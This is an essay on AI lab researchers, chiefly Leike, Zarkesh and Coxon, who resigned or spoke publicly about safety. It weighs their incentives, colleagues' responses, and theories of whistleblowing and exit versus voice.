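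Leike announced on 28 May 2024 that he was joining Anthropic, eleven days after he criticised OpenAI in public. He said he would continue the Superalignment mission there, including work on supervising AI systems whose output people can't easily check. His later public writing is mostly technical. His early 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*, is more hopeful than anything in his departure statement. The evidence may have improved, and he was in a good position to judge it, but he also worked by then for a company whose strategy depends on alignment being solvable.

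A researcher who moves from one lab to another, as Leike did from OpenAI to Anthropic, is independent only briefly. Leike has been freer to criticise OpenAI since it released its former staff from their non-disparagement terms, but readers can reasonably wonder whether such criticism serves his new employer. When he discusses Anthropic, he is again an insider with confidential information and a job to protect. The move may still have been a good one, but it is a poor example of leaving in order to speak freely.

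### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh resigned and about three months later, on 26 November 2026, published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. One reason it gives for leaving is that Zarkesh had lost confidence that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

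In the letter, Zarkesh expresses a belief that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world. But Zarkesh also sees a problem with this belief. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead is itself good, and compromises on safety become easier to justify when they protect its lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

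Zarkesh uses this to explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do research that makes models more capable. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. Zarkesh also cites Anthropic's removal of a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

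The letter's most serious charge is that Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese labs that trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. Zarkesh adds that the company's hawkish view of China and its distrust of competitors have made cooperation harder. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic needs that distrust because the more charitably it sees OpenAI, the harder it is to defend its own speed on safety grounds.

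Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation, and the precedents it has set on transparency. More recently, the company embedded outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These recent steps are evidence against the letter's argument, since a company that always put its lead first would not have taken them. They may show that the standard is hard to meet but achievable.

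The claim about net harm is the hardest to assess because it depends on how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would have moved if Anthropic had never existed, and Zarkesh offers no estimate of that. The argument about incentives is easier to accept because it applies to any lab whose staff think they are the responsible ones, and it doesn't rely on secret information.

Zarkesh had doubts while still employed, but did not see "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left." Some employees who seem to be keeping quiet may therefore not have worked out what they think yet. But someone who has given up a job at Anthropic also has reason to want the decision to look right. Zarkesh then spent three months talking to people at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, many of whom probably had their own criticisms of the company.

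Zarkesh still wants Anthropic to use its position well, especially in talks about how labs might slow down together. In the letter, Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text that labs usually keep private. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but acknowledges that OpenAI may favour a limit based on the measure because it would suit OpenAI. The measure is also only a rough guide to danger, since later training and safeguards change how a model behaves.

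### Old knowledge and new interests

Campbell left OpenAI in 2024 and testified about it in 2026, so her knowledge of GPT-4 releases may be a poor guide to how the company reviews its current models. Zarkesh's knowledge of Anthropic is much more recent, but the letter's judgments about OpenAI's intentions come from outside OpenAI.

Time does not end the duty of confidentiality either. Testimony can partly get round it, because a private agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering a question in court. That may be one reason Campbell was much more specific there than in her note. But witnesses answer only the questions lawyers ask. Musk's team called Campbell because her story helped its case, and had no reason to look for a former colleague who thought OpenAI's safety work was fine. The judge narrowed the questions further. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial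 intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Musk's side also paid Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour and Schizer $1,500 an hour for their expert opinions.

The former employees also have new careers to consider. Adler has newsletter readers to keep, Brundage's institute needs people to believe that audits are necessary, and Leike and Markov went to work for a competitor. These interests matter less when others can check the claim. OpenAI's records should show whether its safety board reviewed a particular model before release, but no record is likely to settle whether the charter was a smoke screen.

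## Leaving, staying silent, or speaking while employed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

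*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's whole thread, much of which concerns how lab staff talk. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, he wrote, "but I hear the same people express fear privately." He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

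If he was right, some senior people had given the public a milder opinion than the one they held, which is worse than keeping quiet.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to."

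Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, largely agreed with Coxon in a thread he wrote in a personal capacity. "The more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

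In their official responses, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the time "calls for extreme caution," and two OpenAI safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI also told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, Nolan reported.

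Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, calling for AI companies to slow down. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress, whereas Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had "cost nothing and changed nothing." Coxon was more generous and called the essay "a substantial step towards what I was talking about," according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). Actually slowing down would cost Anthropic far more than publishing an essay, but Paddo's verdict still seems a little harsh, since the company was preparing to sell shares to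 the public and investors don't usually like hearing that a company wants to slow down.

### The July letter

Lab employees had already spoken in large numbers six weeks earlier, through a petition published on 28 July. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026). It called for international work, with US backing, on ways to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but not for an immediate slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

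The letter's signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic cofounders, Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A junior researcher at Anthropic risked little by signing, because the chief executive had signed too. The letter is good evidence that staff can voice a worry their leaders share, but much weaker evidence that they can contradict those leaders.

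### Objections to Coxon

Critics said that Coxon barely knew Anthropic. He told Mills that he had worked there for four months. Others said six weeks, according to paddo, and the Daily Caller reported that he arrived in July, which would mean about ten weeks at most. Replies from his colleagues Hubinger and Marks answer most of this objection, because both lead teams at Anthropic and know independently of Coxon what people there believe. But they can't vouch for what he wrote about OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years. Pachocki's call for caution doesn't confirm that many OpenAI staff fail to grasp the stakes.

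Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. This seems to conflict with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. He most likely considers taking part in the race irresponsible, however carefully a company does it. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but defended Anthropic's effort, so his agreement does little to resolve the conflict.

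Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which gives him a possible motive to hurt Anthropic. That motive is not very convincing, because he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly and wanted restraints that would cost both companies money. His colleagues' replies are not evidence for or against it.

Somebody had also planned the announcement. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Coxon later told ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response." That remark understates the preparation, though he could have talked to a newspaper without expecting more than 100 million views. Still, a person who resigns partly to warn the public has good reason to plan the announcement. The head of alignment science also agreed with him, which a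 press embargo wouldn't explain.

Coxon proposed agreements between US labs to slow down and raised the possibility of a ban, so Forlini (2026) wasn't quite fair to complain that he had not said what anyone was supposed to do. But Coxon gave these ideas two sentences and didn't explain who would enforce either one.

The replies show only that people at Anthropic believe the danger is real, not that it is. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, though not an unusual one. Nolan points to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Those researchers may be wrong in the same way as Hubinger.

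### What changed afterwards

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in February 2026. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Hubinger's reply got 41 million.

It is hard to say why this resignation spread so much further. Paddo credits the replies, in which people still at the company confirmed a departing employee's claim. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. By September 2026 the public was already angry about data centres, and 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false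 ones, so we can't judge from the view count whether Coxon was more right than Leike.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom paddo cites, called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who privately held a view began to state it once others had. This may describe some of the people who spoke up. It doesn't fit Hubinger very well, because he had been giving similar warnings for years, as Newton noted, but to a smaller audience.

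The polls are suggestive, but they can't isolate Coxon's effect. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In early October 2026, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported a higher figure from another poll. People can fear that AI *could* threaten human survival without thinking it likely to destroy humanity, so some of the rise probably comes from the wording. The Hugging Face attack also happened between the two polls.

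Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's influence is easy to overstate, however. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development before he resigned. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation two days after the thread, but it concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's essay came four days after the thread. Coxon may have hastened it or made it blunter, but Amodei had already signed the July letter.

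### When silence is dishonest

Leaving is the honest alternative to silence only if staying silent is dishonest, which depends on what the employee says and what other people have reason to infer.

An executive who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20% but tells a journalist it is negligible is lying. If the journalist asks whether the company's models are safe and the same executive talks for five minutes about its safeguards, every sentence may be true, but the executive has misled the journalist if they leave thinking the executive isn't worried. Coxon accused senior people of doing roughly this. He didn't name them, so nobody can check how often it happens or whether particular statements were deceptive rather than tactful.

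Employees are not dishonest merely because they don't volunteer their views. An engineer who works on data pipelines and never talks to the press or posts about AI risk has made no public claims about it. People keep most of their opinions about their employers to themselves, and outsiders don't normally take that as an endorsement.

In some jobs, staying silent can deceive people because the work depends on their trust. A safety researcher whose name appears on a report about a new model is vouching for it to some extent, and readers could fairly assume that an author with grave doubts about releasing it would have mentioned them. A recruiter who tells candidates about the company's careful culture, but leaves out that half of the safety team wants to stop, is in a similar position.

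Coxon's thread shows how easily an honest person can give a misleading impression. He wrote that he had spent three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic," which was true, but readers could easily think he had spent much more than a few months at Anthropic. He corrected the impression the next day by telling Mills how long he had been there.

Silence can also be wrong without being dishonest. The philosopher Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the duty to speak comes from taking part in a wrong. He was attacking the standard view, on which the duty comes from being able to prevent serious harm. On Davis's theory, which he called the complicity theory, people must reveal what they know when all of these hold:

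- They learned it through their work for an organisation that they belong to voluntarily.
- They believe that the organisation, although legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
- They believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak.
- Both beliefs are justified and true.

A pretraining researcher fits the third condition well, because their job is to make models more capable. If racing to superintelligence is seriously wrong, that researcher is helping to do it. An alignment researcher can reply that their work makes the outcome less bad, although a lab may also use their results to justify releasing a model sooner. Most of the disagreement is about the second condition. Hubinger evidently thinks Anthropic is doing its best in a bad situation, and under Davis's theory, someone who believes that has no duty to expose the company.

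Resigning doesn't necessarily end complicity either, because a researcher's past work keeps contributing if the company still uses it. A pretraining researcher who thinks the race is wrong and quits silently may therefore have done less than Davis would ask, while a colleague who stays and speaks out may have done enough.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) wrote that people can respond to an organisation getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more of a chance. But those who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses the people who would have argued hardest for improving it. OpenAI lost safety staff in much this way in 2024.

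Hirschman also noticed that exit works differently when an organisation's output affects everybody. Someone can avoid a bad car by not buying it again, but a researcher who leaves a lab because it might cause a catastrophe is still exposed to that catastrophe. Leaving protects them only if it helps to change the lab's behaviour, so a public resignation makes more sense for them than a quiet one.

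The same problem can make people stay too long. Hirschman argued that as an organisation gets worse, its members can become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst, and that leaving gets harder the longer they put it off. Coxon described Anthropic as reasoning in almost the same way that it has to take part in the race despite the risk, because others would be less responsible. An employee can make the same argument about their own job. It may be true, but it would be just as persuasive at a lab that had become reckless. An employee who uses this argument would do well to decide in advance what would make them leave, and to tell a friend outside the company.

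In 1993 Hirschman returned to the subject to explain the fall of East Germany, where exit had strengthened voice because people who left in 1989 helped provoke protests by those who stayed. The replies to Coxon look like a very small example of the same effect. He gave up any influence he had inside Anthropic, but his departure prompted several people there to restate their fears to a far larger audience.

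### Leaving or staying

Leaving removes a conflict of interest. A researcher with unvested shares gains when the company does well, and may not notice how much this affects their opinion of it. Brundage wanted to be less biased and to have others see him that way, and Zarkesh recognised some motivated reasoning only after resigning. A former employee can also criticise the company without asking permission.

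Giving something up is evidence of sincerity, too. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation," because none of his equity there had vested. But the sacrifice is easier for someone who already owns shares in OpenAI than for a new graduate. It is also evidence only of what the person believes, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken causes.

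Researchers who leave lose access and influence. Hubinger can see how Anthropic's alignment work is going, argue about it in meetings, and tell the public that there is no plan. Within a year, Coxon will know much less than Hubinger about the newest models, and he still owes both companies confidentiality. Safety teams are small, so each departure matters, and the replacement may be less worried or less willing to argue.

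That last argument applies mostly to people who work on safety, and Coxon worked on pretraining. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses someone who was making its models more capable, which is presumably part of what a person with his beliefs would want. The effect on the pace of progress is small, because a large lab can replace almost anyone. But a pretraining researcher has less reason than an alignment researcher to think that staying reduces the risk.

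Some people have defended working inside labs while agreeing that the danger is severe. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, imagined a company that mostly ignores the danger but employs about ten people who take it seriously. They could put cheap precautions in place, as long as these didn't slow the company down much. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) publicly explained why he was joining the company to work on its models' character, even though he gave AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future.

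Others want people to speak more plainly, wherever they work. Nate Soares (2025), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should say what they believe, loudly and often. In his experience, listeners take the danger less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. On this view, the careful phrasing Coxon complained about is bad strategy even when it isn't deceptive.

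Coxon resigned, but his appeal to lab researchers does not require them to quit. He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway," or "take this moment to call for different conditions."

### Who can speak from inside

Most of the lab staff who backed Coxon by name were hard to punish. Hubinger and Marks lead teams, and Pachocki is a chief scientist. Firing Hubinger for saying that AI might kill everyone would have badly hurt a company that presents itself as the most worried about safety. A junior engineer doesn't have that protection, and may need their manager's goodwill for a promotion or their job for a work visa. The law doesn't generally protect public posts about AI risk.

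Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority could therefore be slightly misleading, even if he is right about his colleagues. If seniority made it safer to talk, outsiders would hear more worry from senior people whether or not they were more worried.

What the employee wants to say also matters. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best, and within a week his chief executive publicly agreed with Coxon. A second-year researcher would test Anthropic's tolerance much more by writing, under their own name, that the company should stop training new models and that Amodei's essay was an excuse for carrying on. Anthropic might tolerate that, but the replies to Coxon don't show whether it would.

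Speaking publicly while working at OpenAI seems to have become easier since 2024, when all four of its then-current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter withheld their names. In September 2026, two of its safety staff were willing to call for a slowdown. The company may have grown more tolerant, or the opinion may have become safer to express once Pachocki and others at the top had said similar things. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter by name while working at Google DeepMind, but he is well known, so his example is little evidence of what his junior colleagues can risk. The public replies to Coxon provide no evidence about how safe it is to speak at xAI or the Chinese labs.

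For junior staff, a joint letter is probably the most realistic way to speak in public. A company can quietly sideline one employee who signs a statement, but it can't easily do that to several hundred. However, hundreds of people have to agree on the text, so it tends to omit the sharpest criticism. *Pacing the Frontier* was mild enough for Amodei to sign, and anyone who thought he was part of the problem would have had to say so elsewhere.
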